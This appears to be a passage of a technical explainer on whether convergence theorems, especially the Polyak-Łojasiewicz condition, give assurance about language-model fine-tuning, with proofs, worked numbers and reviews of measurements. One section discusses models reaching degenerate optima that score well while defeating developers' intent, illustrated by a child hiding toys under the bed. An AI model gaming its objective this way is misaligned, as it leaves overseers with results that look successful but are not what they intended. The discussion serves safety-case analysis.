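# How much assurance convergence theorems give about fine-tuning outcomes

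## What a convergence theorem promises

A convergence theorem is a mathematical proof that a training algorithm, usually gradient descent or a variant, approaches a stated target if stated conditions hold. The target is either a point where the gradient of the loss is zero or the lowest loss the model can reach. Mathematicians proved the basic results in the 1960s, and machine-learning researchers have since extended them to neural networks and to fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a smaller, more specific dataset or reward. Developers fine-tune language models to follow instructions or to refuse dangerous requests. How much assurance a convergence proof gives that the model will do these things depends on the theorem's conditions and on how closely low loss corresponds to good behaviour.

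### Loss, gradient descent and the two conditions

A neural network computes its output from an input and a long list of adjustable numbers, the parameters, written θ. The loss L(θ) is a number that measures how badly the network does on its training data with those parameters. When developers fine-tune on example answers, the loss is small if the model gives those answers high probability. When they fine-tune on a reward, minimizing the loss means maximizing the reward. L* is the infimum of the loss, the largest number that L(θ) never falls below.

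The gradient ∇L(θ) is the list of slopes of the loss in each parameter, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent takes repeated steps the other way:

θ(next) = θ − η∇L(θ)

The step size η is a small positive number that the developer chooses. Fine-tuning follows the same update rule as any other training, but it uses different data and starts from a trained model instead of random numbers.

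The theorem needs two conditions on the loss. The first is smoothness, a bound β on how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move:

‖∇L(θ) − ∇L(θ′)‖ ≤ β‖θ − θ′‖

If β = 100, moving the parameters by a distance of 0.01 changes the gradient by at most 1. Smoothness matters because gradient descent chooses each step using only the gradient at the starting point, and the step can overshoot if the gradient changes much along the way.

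The second condition is the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality, or PL condition, with a constant μ > 0:

½‖∇L(θ)‖² ≥ μ(L(θ) − L*)

The difference L − L* is the excess loss, the amount that training could still remove. Under the PL condition, the gradient can be small only where the excess loss is small. With μ = 0.1 and an excess loss of 2, for example, the gradient has length at least 0.63. At a stationary point, a setting of the parameters where the gradient is zero, the PL inequality implies L = L*. Every stationary point is therefore a global minimum, a setting with the lowest training loss the model can reach.

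Polyak (1963), in *Gradient methods for minimizing functionals*, introduced the condition as sufficient for fast convergence of gradient descent. Łojasiewicz published a more general inequality in French the same year. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, gave the condition its present name and showed that it is weaker than most of the conditions optimization theorists had proposed since. It does not require the loss to be convex (bowl-shaped). Their example, the function x² + 3sin²(x), has ripples on its sides but still satisfies the PL condition with μ = 1/32. *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper* (Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt, 2026) revisits the idea and the objections to it, several of which bear directly on fine-tuning.

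### The proof

The argument takes a few lines of algebra. Smoothness implies that the loss after any move from θ to θ′ stays below a parabola:

L(θ′) ≤ L(θ) + ∇L(θ)·(θ′ − θ) + (β/2)‖θ′ − θ‖²

The first two terms on the right extend the slope at θ in a straight line. The last term is the most that curvature can add. A gradient step has θ′ − θ = −η∇L(θ), and substituting this gives

L(next) ≤ L − η‖∇L‖² + (βη²/2)‖∇L‖² = L − η(1 − βη/2)‖∇L‖²

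If η ≤ 1/β, the bracket is at least ½, so

L(next) ≤ L − (η/2)‖∇L‖²

Each step therefore lowers the loss by a definite amount unless the gradient is already zero. Smoothness alone puts no floor under that amount, because the gradient may be tiny while the loss is still high. The PL condition provides the floor. It can be rewritten as ‖∇L‖² ≥ 2μ(L − L*), which turns the last line into

L(next) ≤ L − ημ(L − L*)

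Subtracting L* from both sides gives the result:

L(next) − L* ≤ (1 − ημ)(L − L*)

Every step removes at least a fraction ημ of the remaining excess loss, so after k steps at most (1 − ημ)^k of the original excess is left. Optimization theorists call this exponential decay a linear rate because it is a straight line on a logarithmic plot. Karimi and colleagues prove this bound for η = 1/β. *On skip connections and normalisation layers in deep optimisation* (MacDonald, Valmadre and colleagues, 2022) states a version for any step size below 2/β and explains that β controls whether the loss falls at each step and μ controls by how much.

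### Why the size of μ matters

With β = 100, step size η = 1/β = 0.01 and μ = 0.1, each step removes at least a thousandth of the remaining excess loss, so the theorem guarantees a thousandfold reduction within about 6,900 steps, which is practical. If μ is instead 10⁻⁶, all the theorem's conditions still hold, but it guarantees the same reduction only after about 690 million steps. A run of 10,000 steps would then be guaranteed to reduce the excess loss by only about 0.01%.

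A small μ also limits what we can infer from the gradient at the end of training. The PL condition gives L − L* ≤ ‖∇L‖²/(2μ), so when μ is small, the loss can be far above its minimum even if the gradient is small.

| μ | Steps that guarantee a thousandfold cut in excess loss (β = 100, η = 0.01) | Largest excess loss compatible with a gradient of length 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 6,900 | 0.0005 |
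| 0.001 | about 690,000 | 0.05 |
| 0.000001 | about 690 million | 50 |

A proof that "some μ > 0 exists" gives almost no assurance about a run of finite length. Karimi and colleagues recall that Francis Bach pointed out the problem at a 2015 workshop: μ may be so small that, for any realistic number of steps, the linear rate is slower than the ordinary rate for convex functions. This can happen even in least-squares regression, where μ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Two almost identical input features are enough to push that eigenvalue towards zero.

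The step count is an upper bound, however, and training may need far fewer steps. A tiny μ makes the bound too loose to be informative about a run, but it doesn't necessarily make the run slow. For x² + 3sin²(x), where β = 8 and μ = 1/32, the theorem with η = 1/8 guarantees a thousandfold reduction within about 1,770 steps. Gradient descent starting from x = 2 needs six.

The definition of μ also differs between papers, so its values can't always be compared directly. MacDonald and colleagues leave out the factor ½, and Frei and Gu (2022), in *Proxy Convexity*, put it on the other side of the inequality. A loss with μ = 0.1 in the notation used here has μ = 0.2 in MacDonald and colleagues' notation and μ = 0.4 in Frei and Gu's.

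### Random batches

The proof above assumes that each step uses the exact gradient over all the training data. In practice developers estimate it from a small random batch of examples, a method known as stochastic gradient descent. Karimi and colleagues cover this case as well, with a weaker conclusion. If the average squared length of the batch gradients is at most C², then with a constant step size the expected excess loss after k steps is at most

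(1 − 2μη)^k (L(start) − L*) + βC²η/(4μ)

The first term shrinks as before, but the second, which again has μ in the denominator, does not depend on k. With β = 100, μ = 0.1, C² = 1 and η = 0.01, the second term equals 2.5, so the theorem cannot guarantee an excess loss below 2.5, however long training lasts. Reducing η to 0.00001 lowers this floor to 0.0025, but shrinking the first term a thousandfold then takes about 3.5 million steps.

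The original statement also has a flaw, which Karimi and colleagues acknowledge. A fixed bound C² over the whole parameter space contradicts the PL condition, which requires the gradient to grow without limit as the loss grows. One can fix this by confining the parameters to a bounded region, or by bounding only the deviation of the batch gradients from the true gradient.

An expected value is an average over many hypothetical runs, but a developer usually deploys the model from just one. A bound on the average holds for a single run with 99% confidence only after it is multiplied by 100. Madden, Dall'Anese and Becker (2021), in *High-probability Convergence Bounds for Non-convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove a bound that grows only logarithmically as the permitted failure probability shrinks, so going from 90% to 99% confidence roughly doubles it. To prove this, they assume that very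 large errors in the batch gradient are about as rare as under a Gaussian distribution. They also cite tests in which the errors looked Gaussian for batches of 4,096 examples but not for batches of 32, so the assumption is worth checking when batches are small.

### Weak and strong conclusions

Authors use the word "converges" for several different results. The weakest is that at least one of the parameter settings visited during training has a small gradient. Smoothness alone guarantees only this. With η = 1/β, each step of gradient descent lowers the loss by at least (η/2)‖∇L‖². The total decrease cannot exceed the initial excess loss Δ, so gradient descent must reach a gradient of length ε or less within 2βΔ/ε² steps. For β = 100, Δ = 1 and ε = 0.01, this bound is two million steps.

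The theorem guarantees a small gradient at some step of training, but not necessarily at the last, which produces the model a developer would usually keep. Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* that one can find the right step by computing the gradient at every iteration. Even then, a small gradient would not establish much. A stationary point can be a local minimum, where no nearby setting has lower loss, but it can also be a local maximum, a saddle point, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others, or a point on a high plateau. Carmon, Duchi and colleagues (2017) write in *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* that, for smooth functions in general, a near-stationary point is "certainly insufficient for any type of optimality". They also prove that no algorithm can improve on the 1/ε² dependence by more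 than a constant factor if smoothness is the only assumption.

A stronger conclusion is that training reaches a second-order stationary point, where the gradient is zero and the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue, so the loss does not curve downward in any direction. This rules out ordinary saddle points. Jin and colleagues show that, with an additional bound on how fast the Hessian changes, gradient descent with small random perturbations finds an approximate version of such a point in about 1/ε² steps, apart from factors that grow only logarithmically with the number of parameters. With random batches, the count rises to about 1/ε⁴. Without smoothness of the individual batch losses, it is also multiplied by the number of parameters, which makes the bound useless in practice for a model with billions of them.

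Without the perturbations, gradient descent from a random start still ends at a second-order stationary point with probability one if it converges, but *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (2017) shows that this can take exponential time. A fine-tuning run with a fixed compute budget may stop well before then.

A second-order stationary point can still be a bad local minimum. For some problems, such as matrix completion (filling in the missing entries of a table), theorists have proved that all such points are nearly global minima. For neural networks, Jin and colleagues rely instead on the observation that the local minima found in training tend to work well on test data.

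The strongest conclusion is that the loss approaches its global minimum. The PL condition gives this conclusion, with a bound that holds at every step, including the last. The proof is short, even though global minimization of smooth functions is intractable in general. Carmon and colleagues cite a classical result by Nemirovski and Yudin that the worst-case computation grows exponentially with the number of parameters. The PL condition avoids this problem by excluding the hard functions, so the guarantee depends almost entirely on whether the loss satisfies the condition.

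The PL assumption cannot hold everywhere for neural networks. Frei and Gu note that even a single neuron with the common ReLU activation has a stationary point that is not a global minimum. Theorems about networks therefore use a local PL condition, which requires the inequality only in a region around the starting point or along the training path. MacDonald and colleagues state the corresponding theorem, which differs from the global one in two respects. The whole training path must stay inside the region, which someone must prove or observe, and the loss converges to the lowest value within that region. If the best parameters lie outside it, training misses them even though the theorem holds. Guaranteeing that training reaches a global minimum therefore also requires showing that the region contains one.

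### From minimal training loss to intended behaviour

Suppose that all the conditions hold, μ is comfortably large and training has driven the loss to its global minimum. The loss in question is an average over the training data. Developers care about behaviour on inputs that the model will meet later, and learning theory has a standard way of dividing up the difference. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split the excess error of a trained model on new data into three parts:

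- Approximation error is the error that remains because the best function the model can represent falls short of the best function there is.
- Estimation error comes from minimizing the loss on a finite sample in place of the whole population of cases from which the sample came.
- Optimization error comes from stopping before the training loss has reached its minimum.

A convergence theorem addresses only the optimization error. Suppose that on new data the best possible predictor has a loss of 0.20, the best setting of this network has 0.22, the exact minimizer of the training loss has 0.60, and the trained model has 0.63. Of the trained model's 0.43 excess loss over the best possible predictor, approximation accounts for 0.02, estimation for 0.38 and optimization for 0.03. Running the algorithm to perfect convergence would lower the loss from 0.63 to 0.60.

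The theorem bounds the excess loss on the training data, but the optimization error in the decomposition is a difference in loss on new data, so the bound does not necessarily limit that error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) treats all three parts of the decomposition as non-negative. The optimization error can be negative, however, because a model whose training stops early may do better on new data than the exact minimizer of the training loss, which can fit more of the noise in the training data. Developers stop training early for this reason.

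The balance between the parts depends on what is scarce. Bottou and Bousquet call a learning problem small-scale if the number of examples limits it, and large-scale if computing time does. In a small-scale problem one can make the optimization error negligible simply by training longer, and the other two parts decide the outcome. Fine-tuning on a few thousand curated examples looks small-scale in this sense. If so, a convergence theorem settles the part of the error that was least in doubt. (Fine-tuning on a reward, where the model can keep generating new attempts, may be closer to the large-scale case.)

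The conditions used to prove convergence can also make a simple bound on estimation error uninformative. For models that are linear in d parameters and have n training examples, a classical bound on the estimation error is proportional to √(d/n), which is too large to be useful once parameters outnumber examples. Yet MacDonald and colleagues observe that the usual derivation of the PL condition for networks is vacuous unless the model is over-parameterized, meaning that it has more trainable parameters than output values to fit. Madden and colleagues combine their convergence bound with a generalization bound and show that, for a suitable number of passes through the data, the loss on new data approaches the training minimum as the sample grows. Their result covers estimation error as well, but only for a loss that satisfies the PL condition, and it assumes that new cases come from the same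 distribution as the training data.

There is also a gap, separate from these three errors, between the objective and what the developers intend. The loss or reward is a formula that the developers wrote down or learned from human ratings, and it usually captures only part of what they want. Maier and colleagues argue that a model can be nearly optimal on its stated objective and still fall arbitrarily far short of the developers' intent. This is hard to dispute, since a bound on one quantity does not limit another unless the two are related, and no convergence theorem establishes that relation. Their further claim, that strong optimization will probably make the shortfall worse, is more contentious.

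Suppose a parent promises a child pocket money for a clear bedroom floor and checks by glancing in from the door. The child can earn the full amount by putting the toys away in their boxes or by pushing them all under the bed. Putting them away is an intended optimum, a solution that scores well in training and also behaves as the developers want outside it. Pushing them under the bed is a degenerate optimum, one that scores as well or better but in an unwanted way. A proof that the child will end up earning the full amount does not show which of the two the child will do.

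If the parent adds a bonus for speed, pushing the toys under the bed becomes the only way to get the maximum reward, because it is quicker. A global convergence theorem, which left both outcomes possible before, now guarantees the unwanted one, and the guarantee is stronger the more closely the theorem's conditions are met.

Checking a convergence theorem therefore starts with its premises. The first is the PL condition, along with the size of μ, because the strong conclusion depends on this condition. Next come smoothness during actual training and the theorems about supervised fine-tuning, including whether their conditions were tested or assumed. The next question is which minimum training reaches, since the best-scoring solution may itself be unwanted, and solutions with the same training loss may behave differently. These checks are needed before judging safety cases, which are structured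 arguments that a system is safe in a given use, and deciding how much weight the theorem should have in them.

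## Checking whether the PL condition holds for a large network

The PL condition has to hold at every parameter setting that training visits, and nobody can confirm this for a large network by testing settings one at a time. Theorists usually derive the condition from the tangent kernel, a matrix that describes how the network's outputs respond to changes in its parameters. Many claims that large networks satisfy the PL condition depend on this derivation, but it applies to squared loss, and developers usually fine-tune language models with cross-entropy loss.

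### From the tangent kernel to μ

Put all the network's outputs on the training examples into one vector F(θ), and the target values into a vector y. The residual r = F(θ) − y holds the errors, and the squared loss is L = ½‖r‖². Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs, with a row for each output and a column for each parameter. The chain rule gives ∇L = Jᵀr, so

‖∇L‖² = rᵀJJᵀr = rᵀKr

The matrix K = JJᵀ is the tangent kernel. Each entry is the inner product of two outputs' gradients, so it is large when a parameter change that raises one output also raises the other.

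None of K's eigenvalues is negative. If the smallest is λ_min, then rᵀKr is at least λ_min‖r‖², which equals 2λ_min L. Squared loss is never negative either, so L* ≥ 0 and

½‖∇L‖² ≥ λ_min L ≥ λ_min(L − L*)

This is the PL condition with μ = λ_min. If the loss is an average over n outputs instead of a sum, μ = λ_min/n.

Suppose a model has two parameters and two training examples, and the gradients of its outputs are (1, 0) and (1, 0.1). The kernel has eigenvalues of about 2.005 and 0.005. If both outputs are too high by 1, the same parameter change corrects both, and the PL ratio, ½‖∇L‖²/(L − L*), is about 2. If one output is too high by 1 and the other too low by 1, the corrections almost cancel and the ratio is about 0.005. The proof must cover the worst case, so it gives μ ≈ 0.005. A safety dataset could have this structure if it contains two nearly identical prompts, one that the model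 should answer and one that it should refuse.

### What theorists have proved for wide networks

Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2022), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, argue that over-parameterized models satisfy the PL condition on most of their parameter space. The exceptions lie around the settings where K is singular (λ_min = 0). For a model with m parameters and n outputs, these settings should form a set with m − n + 1 fewer dimensions than the whole space.

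The PL condition fails, for example, in a model with two parameters whose single output is the product w₁w₂ and whose target is 1. Its kernel is w₁² + w₂², which is zero only at the origin, where the gradient vanishes although the loss is ½. At any point within 0.1 of the origin, the μ guaranteed by the kernel is at most 0.01, but at w₁ = w₂ = 1 it is 2. *A Local Polyak-Lojasiewicz and Descent Lemma of Gradient Descent* (2025) similarly proves that no μ above zero works everywhere for a two-layer linear network, unless setting both weight matrices to zero minimizes the loss. LoRA, which fine-tunes a weight matrix by adding a trainable product of two thin matrices, has the same kind of saddle point where both are zero. The usual implementation avoids starting there by initializing one matrix to zero and the other to random values.

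The dimension count is a heuristic, and it gives no value for μ. The theorem that Liu and colleagues prove is about wide networks near a random starting point. At such a point the smallest eigenvalue has some positive value λ₀, as long as the training data are not degenerate (two identical inputs would make them so). As the network gets wider, its outputs become closer to linear functions of the parameters within a ball of fixed radius R. The kernel then changes little inside the ball, and its smallest eigenvalue stays above the desired μ. For a network with h hidden layers and a linear output layer, the sufficient width grows, apart from logarithmic factors, in proportion to

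nR^(6h+2)/(λ₀ − μ)²

With ten hidden layers the exponent is 62, so doubling the radius multiplies this width by about 5 × 10¹⁸.

Liu and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees the region contains a global minimum. This condition, PL*, is stricter than PL because it compares the gradient with L itself instead of L − L*. If PL* holds in a large enough ball around the starting point, the ball contains a solution with zero loss, and gradient descent with a small enough step size reaches it. The radius must be at least 2Λ‖r‖/μ, where r is the residual at the start and Λ bounds how fast the outputs change with the parameters. A smaller μ therefore means establishing the condition over a larger ball.

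The most important difference from fine-tuning is that the theorem assumes random Gaussian weights, while fine-tuning starts from a trained model, whose kernel may have a much smaller λ_min. The architecture also differs. Liu and colleagues cover feedforward networks and extend the result to convolutional and residual ones, but a language model is a transformer, which also contains attention layers.

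Other theorists have reduced the required width. *Global Convergence of Deep Networks with One Wide Layer* (Nguyen and Mondelli, 2020) lists three earlier theorems for deep networks, which require the width of every hidden layer to grow as the fourth, eighth or twenty-fourth power of the number N of training examples. For 1,000 examples, that means 10¹², 10²⁴ or 10⁷² neurons per layer, before constants and factors for depth. Nguyen and Mondelli's own theorem requires only one layer of width N, directly after the input. The remaining layers can have constant width, as long as they never widen towards the output.

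The width of N is enough only with a specially chosen initialization. With the common Xavier initialization, the required width rises to about N², or a million neurons for 1,000 examples. The theorem also assumes squared loss and a smooth activation function whose slope never falls below a positive constant, which excludes ReLU.

The convergence guarantee does not require the labels to be correct. If its conditions hold, gradient descent will fit randomly assigned labels to zero loss, just as it fits accurate ones.

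Even the milder width requirements call for networks much wider than those used in practice. Balboni and Bacciu (2022), in *An Empirical Verification of Wide Networks Theory*, give the example of VGG19, an image classifier with 144 million parameters in 19 layers, trained on 1.3 million images. A requirement that grows with the square of the number of training examples, N, would call for about a trillion parameters per layer. Islamov, Ajroldi and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Characterization of Neural Networks without Over-Parametrization*, cite N^(3/2) as the weakest width requirement they know of, and note that it would call for a network with billions of parameters even for MNIST, a small dataset of handwritten digits. Nguyen and Mondelli's requirement, which grows with N, is lower.

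### Counting parameters against outputs

A quick way to rule out the kernel proof is to compare the number of outputs with the number of trainable parameters. K has one row for each output, and its rank cannot exceed the number of trainable parameters, so if there are more outputs than parameters, K is singular and the proof gives μ = 0. The output count must include every output the training data constrain. Liu and colleagues point out that n examples with c outputs each give n × c equations to solve.

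A model with 7 billion parameters might have 32 layers and attention matrices of size 4,096 × 4,096. Rank-8 LoRA on each layer's query and value matrices trains 32 × 2 × 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) parameters, or about 4.2 million. If the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, each token the model is trained to predict adds 32,000 outputs.

| Fine-tuning task | Outputs to fit | Trainable parameters | Can the kernel be non-singular? |
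|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 two-way labels, LoRA | 2,000 | 4.2 million | Yes |
| 2 million target tokens, LoRA | 64 billion | 4.2 million | No |
| 2 million target tokens, all parameters | 64 billion | 7 billion | No |

With LoRA, the limit is 131 target tokens, about the length of one paragraph. Training all 7 billion parameters raises the limit to about 220,000 tokens. Staying within the limit shows only that λ_min can be positive. Someone still has to measure it, because for the 1,000 labels it could be 1 or 10⁻⁹.

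If a network has fewer parameters than outputs to fit, the kernel proof fails, but the PL condition may still hold. The proof needs the inequality to hold for every possible residual, but only some residuals occur in training. Suppose one parameter w has to fit two conflicting labels, 1 and −1, so that the loss is ½(w − 1)² + ½(w + 1)² = w² + 1. The kernel is singular because there are two outputs and only one parameter. But the lowest possible loss is 1 and the gradient is 2w, so the PL ratio equals 2 everywhere except at the minimum, and the condition holds with μ = 2.

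Liu and colleagues prove that if the kernel is singular at some point, PL* fails there for at least one choice of labels. This is weaker than their statement that under-parameterized models "never" satisfy PL*. They also conjecture that many large models with too few parameters for the theorem behave as if they had enough, at least until training is stopped early. For these models, they propose requiring PL* only while the loss is above a chosen threshold. The conjecture may well be right for fine-tuning, where the pretrained model already predicts most tokens well, but testing it would require measurements along the training path.

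### Cross-entropy

Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer. For a choice between two answers, the model can compute a single score w, called a logit, and the loss is log(1 + e⁻ʷ). The loss approaches zero as w grows but never reaches it, so L* = 0. For large w, the loss and the gradient's magnitude are both close to e⁻ʷ, so the PL ratio is close to ½e⁻ʷ. The ratio is 0.18 at w = 0, 0.0033 at w = 5 and 0.000023 at w = 10. It falls below any positive μ once w is large enough, so no positive μ satisfies the PL condition for all w.

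The condition also fails at the other extreme, when the model is confidently wrong, because the loss grows in proportion to |w| while the gradient never exceeds 1.

Training still converges in this example, but more slowly than linearly. With a step size of 1, the loss after k steps is roughly 1/k, so it falls to 0.001 after about 1,000 steps and to 0.000001 after about a million. The PL condition would guarantee the second thousandfold reduction within the same number of steps as the first.

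This failure is less serious because developers rarely need a loss of exactly zero. Near the solution the ratio is about half the loss, so μ ≈ 0.005 is valid until the loss reaches 0.01, as long as the model does not start extremely wrong. Conflicting data can also restore the condition. If the dataset contains both answers to the same prompt equally often, the best logit is zero, and the PL condition holds near it with μ close to ¼. Uniform PL therefore fails when the model can fit its data perfectly, which is also when the kernel proof for squared loss works best.

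One response is to let μ vary with the parameters. Xiao, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Bilevel Data Curation for LLM Fine-tuning*, do this for a method that selects fine-tuning examples by their effect on a trusted validation set. For a vocabulary of V tokens and a vector u of V logits, they prove that the loss on one token satisfies the PL inequality, with respect to the logits, with

μ(u) = (V − 1)/(2V²) · exp(−√2‖u‖)

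For V = 32,000 and logits of typical size 1, the length ‖u‖ is about 179, so the exponential is e⁻²⁵³ and μ(u) is about 10⁻¹¹⁵.

This number is a lower bound, and the true ratio is easy to calculate. The gradient with respect to the logits is p − e_y, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and e_y has a 1 for the correct token and zeros elsewhere. With logits of this size, the model spreads its probability thinly over the vocabulary, so the squared length of the gradient is close to 1, the loss for a typical token is between 10 and 11, and the PL ratio is about 0.05. The bound is too low by more than 110 orders of magnitude because the proof allows two logits to differ by up to √2‖u‖, which is 253 here, while the actual differences are mostly 1 or 2. The bound is valid but gives almost no information about how fast a model of this size will train.

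Xiao and colleagues extend the bound to the parameters of a one-layer transformer. The resulting μ contains the square of the smallest singular value of a matrix of the model's internal features, and another exponential that shrinks as the output weights grow. The singular value can be positive only if the vocabulary is at least as large as the total number of target tokens in the training and validation data. A vocabulary of 32,000 would allow at most 32,000 target tokens, far fewer than the 2 million in the example above. They conclude that their method comes within a chosen distance of the global optimum "in finite time", but if μ were 10⁻¹¹⁵, this could take more than 10¹¹⁵ steps.

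### Proofs for transformers

Several 2026 papers prove a PL inequality for transformers, each in a restricted setting. *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* uses the tangent kernels of the attention layers to prove it near well-chosen initializations, in the limit of infinite depth and width. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* reduces the training loss to a function of two numbers and proves the inequality in a small region around a local minimum of that function.

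The PL inequality may also hold for only part of a training run. *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* (2026) studies transformers that learn to carry out an optimization algorithm step by step. Its proof establishes the inequality only after an initial phase of training and needs a separate argument for that phase. Such a result could suit fine-tuning, which starts late in a model's overall training, but this proof concerns a simplified model trained from the beginning on a single mathematical task.

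These results show that the PL condition can hold for models with attention, but they don't give a value of μ for a pretrained language model on a particular fine-tuning dataset.

### What measurements show

Researchers can also compute the PL ratio at intervals during training. This requires the gradient over the full training set, which takes a lot of compute but is feasible, and it does not rely on the parameter count or the worst-case residual. The lowest ratio in a run is an estimate of the μ that held along the measured part of the path.

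Aich, Aich and Wade (2025) give the most detailed measurements in *From Sublinear to Linear*. They trained networks with four hidden layers to tell 3s from 8s in 11,982 MNIST images, using squared loss and exact gradients for 250 epochs (passes through the data), with one step per epoch. They tracked the PL ratio, the distance the parameters moved and the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel. The ratios in the table are the lowest between epochs 20 and 200.

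| Width | Step size | Distance moved | Smallest kernel eigenvalue, start to end | Lowest PL ratio | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.001 | 0.174 | 0.079 to 0.062 | 6.87 | 0.049 |
| 1,024 | 0.001 | 1.870 | 0.148 to 0.025 | 4.60 | 0.065 |
| 1,024 | 0.0005 | 0.158 | 0.148 to 0.109 | 14.39 | 0.053 |

At width 1,024, the original step size moved the parameters about ten times as far as in the narrower networks, and the kernel's smallest eigenvalue fell by 83%. Halving the step size, with the same network, data and random seed, kept the parameters close to their starting point and tripled the lowest PL ratio. A value of μ therefore applies only to the training run it was measured on, and a developer who changes the step size has to measure it again. Each configuration ran with only one seed, so the exact ratios may differ with other seeds.

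The ratios are far above what the kernel proof can guarantee. Aich and colleagues compare 6.87 with a theoretical bound of about 0.06, but they computed the kernel on only 100 of the 11,982 images. Adding examples can only lower the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ, so after rescaling for the larger number of examples, the full kernel guarantees at most μ ≈ 0.0005, and possibly much less. This bound has to hold for the worst-case residual, so it can be far below the actual ratios.

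Aich and colleagues also trained a small convolutional network with 736,293 parameters on 25,000 colour images from the CIFAR-10 dataset, this time with random batches and three seeds. The lowest ratios were between 7 and 12. Measuring the kernel was not feasible even at this size, and they call its behaviour in practical convolutional networks and transformers an open empirical question.

Balboni and Bacciu tested whether local measurements predict how much the loss falls during training. They trained fully connected networks of width 500, with six or nine layers, on between 50 and 500 CIFAR-10 images. At each epoch they estimated μ and the smoothness constant β from the network's current state and used them to calculate the expected decrease in loss. Under squared loss, the prediction matched the actual decrease well in later epochs but underestimated it in early ones. They left out configurations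 that ended with an accuracy of 12% or less, where guessing would give 10%. This is reasonable for studying networks that learn, but it removes the runs in which the PL condition was most likely to have failed.

Balboni and Bacciu also tracked the conditioning of a related kernel, built from a layer's outputs instead of their gradients. Existing theory assumes that conditioning deteriorates as the parameters move away from their starting point. Under cross-entropy it worsened only slowly, and with larger step sizes it worsened sharply at first but ended better than it began. If larger networks behave similarly, the theoretical bounds are much too pessimistic for long training runs. However, when Balboni and Bacciu put their measured constants into a bound on the error on new data, the bound was vacuous.

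The results for language are less favourable. Islamov and colleagues trained a three-layer LSTM, an older type of language model, on two standard text collections, and found that μ would have to be between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. With β = 100, even the larger value guarantees a thousandfold reduction in excess loss only after about 7 billion steps. The LSTM trained much faster than this guarantee, so its PL constant did not explain its progress. In a separate classification problem with saddle points, the gradient fell to zero while the loss was still large, which rules out every positive μ.

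Islamov and colleagues propose a weaker condition that allows saddle points and local minima. Let ℓᵢ(θ) be the loss on example i, ℓᵢ* its lowest possible value, and θ* the global minimizer of the total loss closest to θ. With constants a > b > 0, the condition is

∇ℓᵢ(θ)·(θ − θ*) ≥ a(ℓᵢ(θ) − ℓᵢ(θ*)) − b(ℓᵢ(θ) − ℓᵢ*)

Without the last term, whenever an example's loss was higher than at the minimizer θ*, a gradient step on that example would have to move towards θ*. The last term relaxes this requirement. The condition reportedly fits training runs of several architectures, including transformers, without extreme over-parameterization.

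The price is a weaker guarantee. Averaging the inequality over all examples at a stationary point, where the average gradient is zero, gives

L − L* ≤ b/(a − b) · (L* − average of ℓᵢ*)

The term in brackets is the extra loss from having to fit all the examples with one set of parameters. If it is 0.1, with a = 10 and b = 9, a stationary point may have an excess loss of up to 0.9. Allowing such points makes the condition more realistic than PL, but they can be poor solutions. Checking the condition also requires θ*, which nobody knows for a large network.

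As of late 2026, there appear to be no published measurements of the PL ratio for large transformers. Papers usually assume the condition instead. For example, *Gluon* (2025), a paper on optimizers for language models, assumes a layer-by-layer PL condition and cites results on over-parameterized networks to justify it. The existing measurements cover small networks, mostly with squared loss, and the one on language gave a tiny μ. They are weak evidence that μ is comfortably above zero when fine-tuning a large language model.

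### The choice of L*

Every PL ratio depends on L*, which is usually unknown. Researchers commonly replace it with the loss at the end of the run, as Aich and colleagues do, and as Islamov and colleagues do for the LSTM. If that final loss is above L*, the substitution understates the excess loss and makes the ratio too high. It can also hide the failure that the PL condition is supposed to rule out, in which training stalls at a loss above L*.

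Suppose training settles in a local minimum with a loss of 1, although a loss of 0 is possible elsewhere. Near the minimum, the loss is 1 + ½x², where x is the distance from it. Using the final loss of 1 as L* gives a PL ratio of ½x²/½x² = 1 throughout this region, so the condition appears to hold even though the run is stuck at a poor minimum. Using the true L* = 0 gives a ratio of ½x²/(1 + ½x²), which is about 0.005 at x = 0.1 and approaches zero as training converges.

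The same thing happens near any local minimum where the loss curves upward in every direction. *A First-Order Mean Field Control Analysis of Transformer Layers under Cross-Entropy Training* (2026) proves a proposition of this kind for transformers. It gives a PL inequality around a local minimizer if the Hessian is uniformly positive there, ignoring directions that leave the model unchanged. The excess loss in the inequality is the loss minus its value at that local minimizer. The proposition is correct and implies fast convergence once training is nearby, but it doesn't show whether the local minimum is a good one. A reader who sees "PL condition" in a theorem should therefore check which value is subtracted from the loss.

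Measurements by Aich and colleagues show how much the choice of L* can matter. With the larger step size, the width-1,024 network finished with a loss of 0.065, and its lowest PL ratio was 4.60. With the smaller step size, the same network reached 0.053, so 0.065 was not its minimum loss. When the loss in the first run was 0.001 above its final value, using 0.053 instead of 0.065 as L* would divide the ratio by about 13. The true minimum may be even lower, which would reduce the ratio further.

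If the loss cannot be negative, computing the ratio with two values of L* gives bounds on its true value. Setting L* = 0 gives a lower bound, and setting L* to the lowest loss found in any run of the same model on the same data, including longer runs and other seeds, gives an upper bound. If the lower bound stays well above zero, the PL condition held at the measured points whatever the true minimum is.

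If the ratio falls towards zero, the result is ambiguous. With cross-entropy, the ratio can fall even as the loss approaches zero. If the data contain different answers to the same prompt, no model can reach zero loss, so the ratio computed with L* = 0 vanishes at a global minimum as well as at a poor local one. Further runs can show that a minimum is not global by finding a lower loss, but failing to find one does not prove that the minimum is global.

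## Checking whether smoothness holds during training

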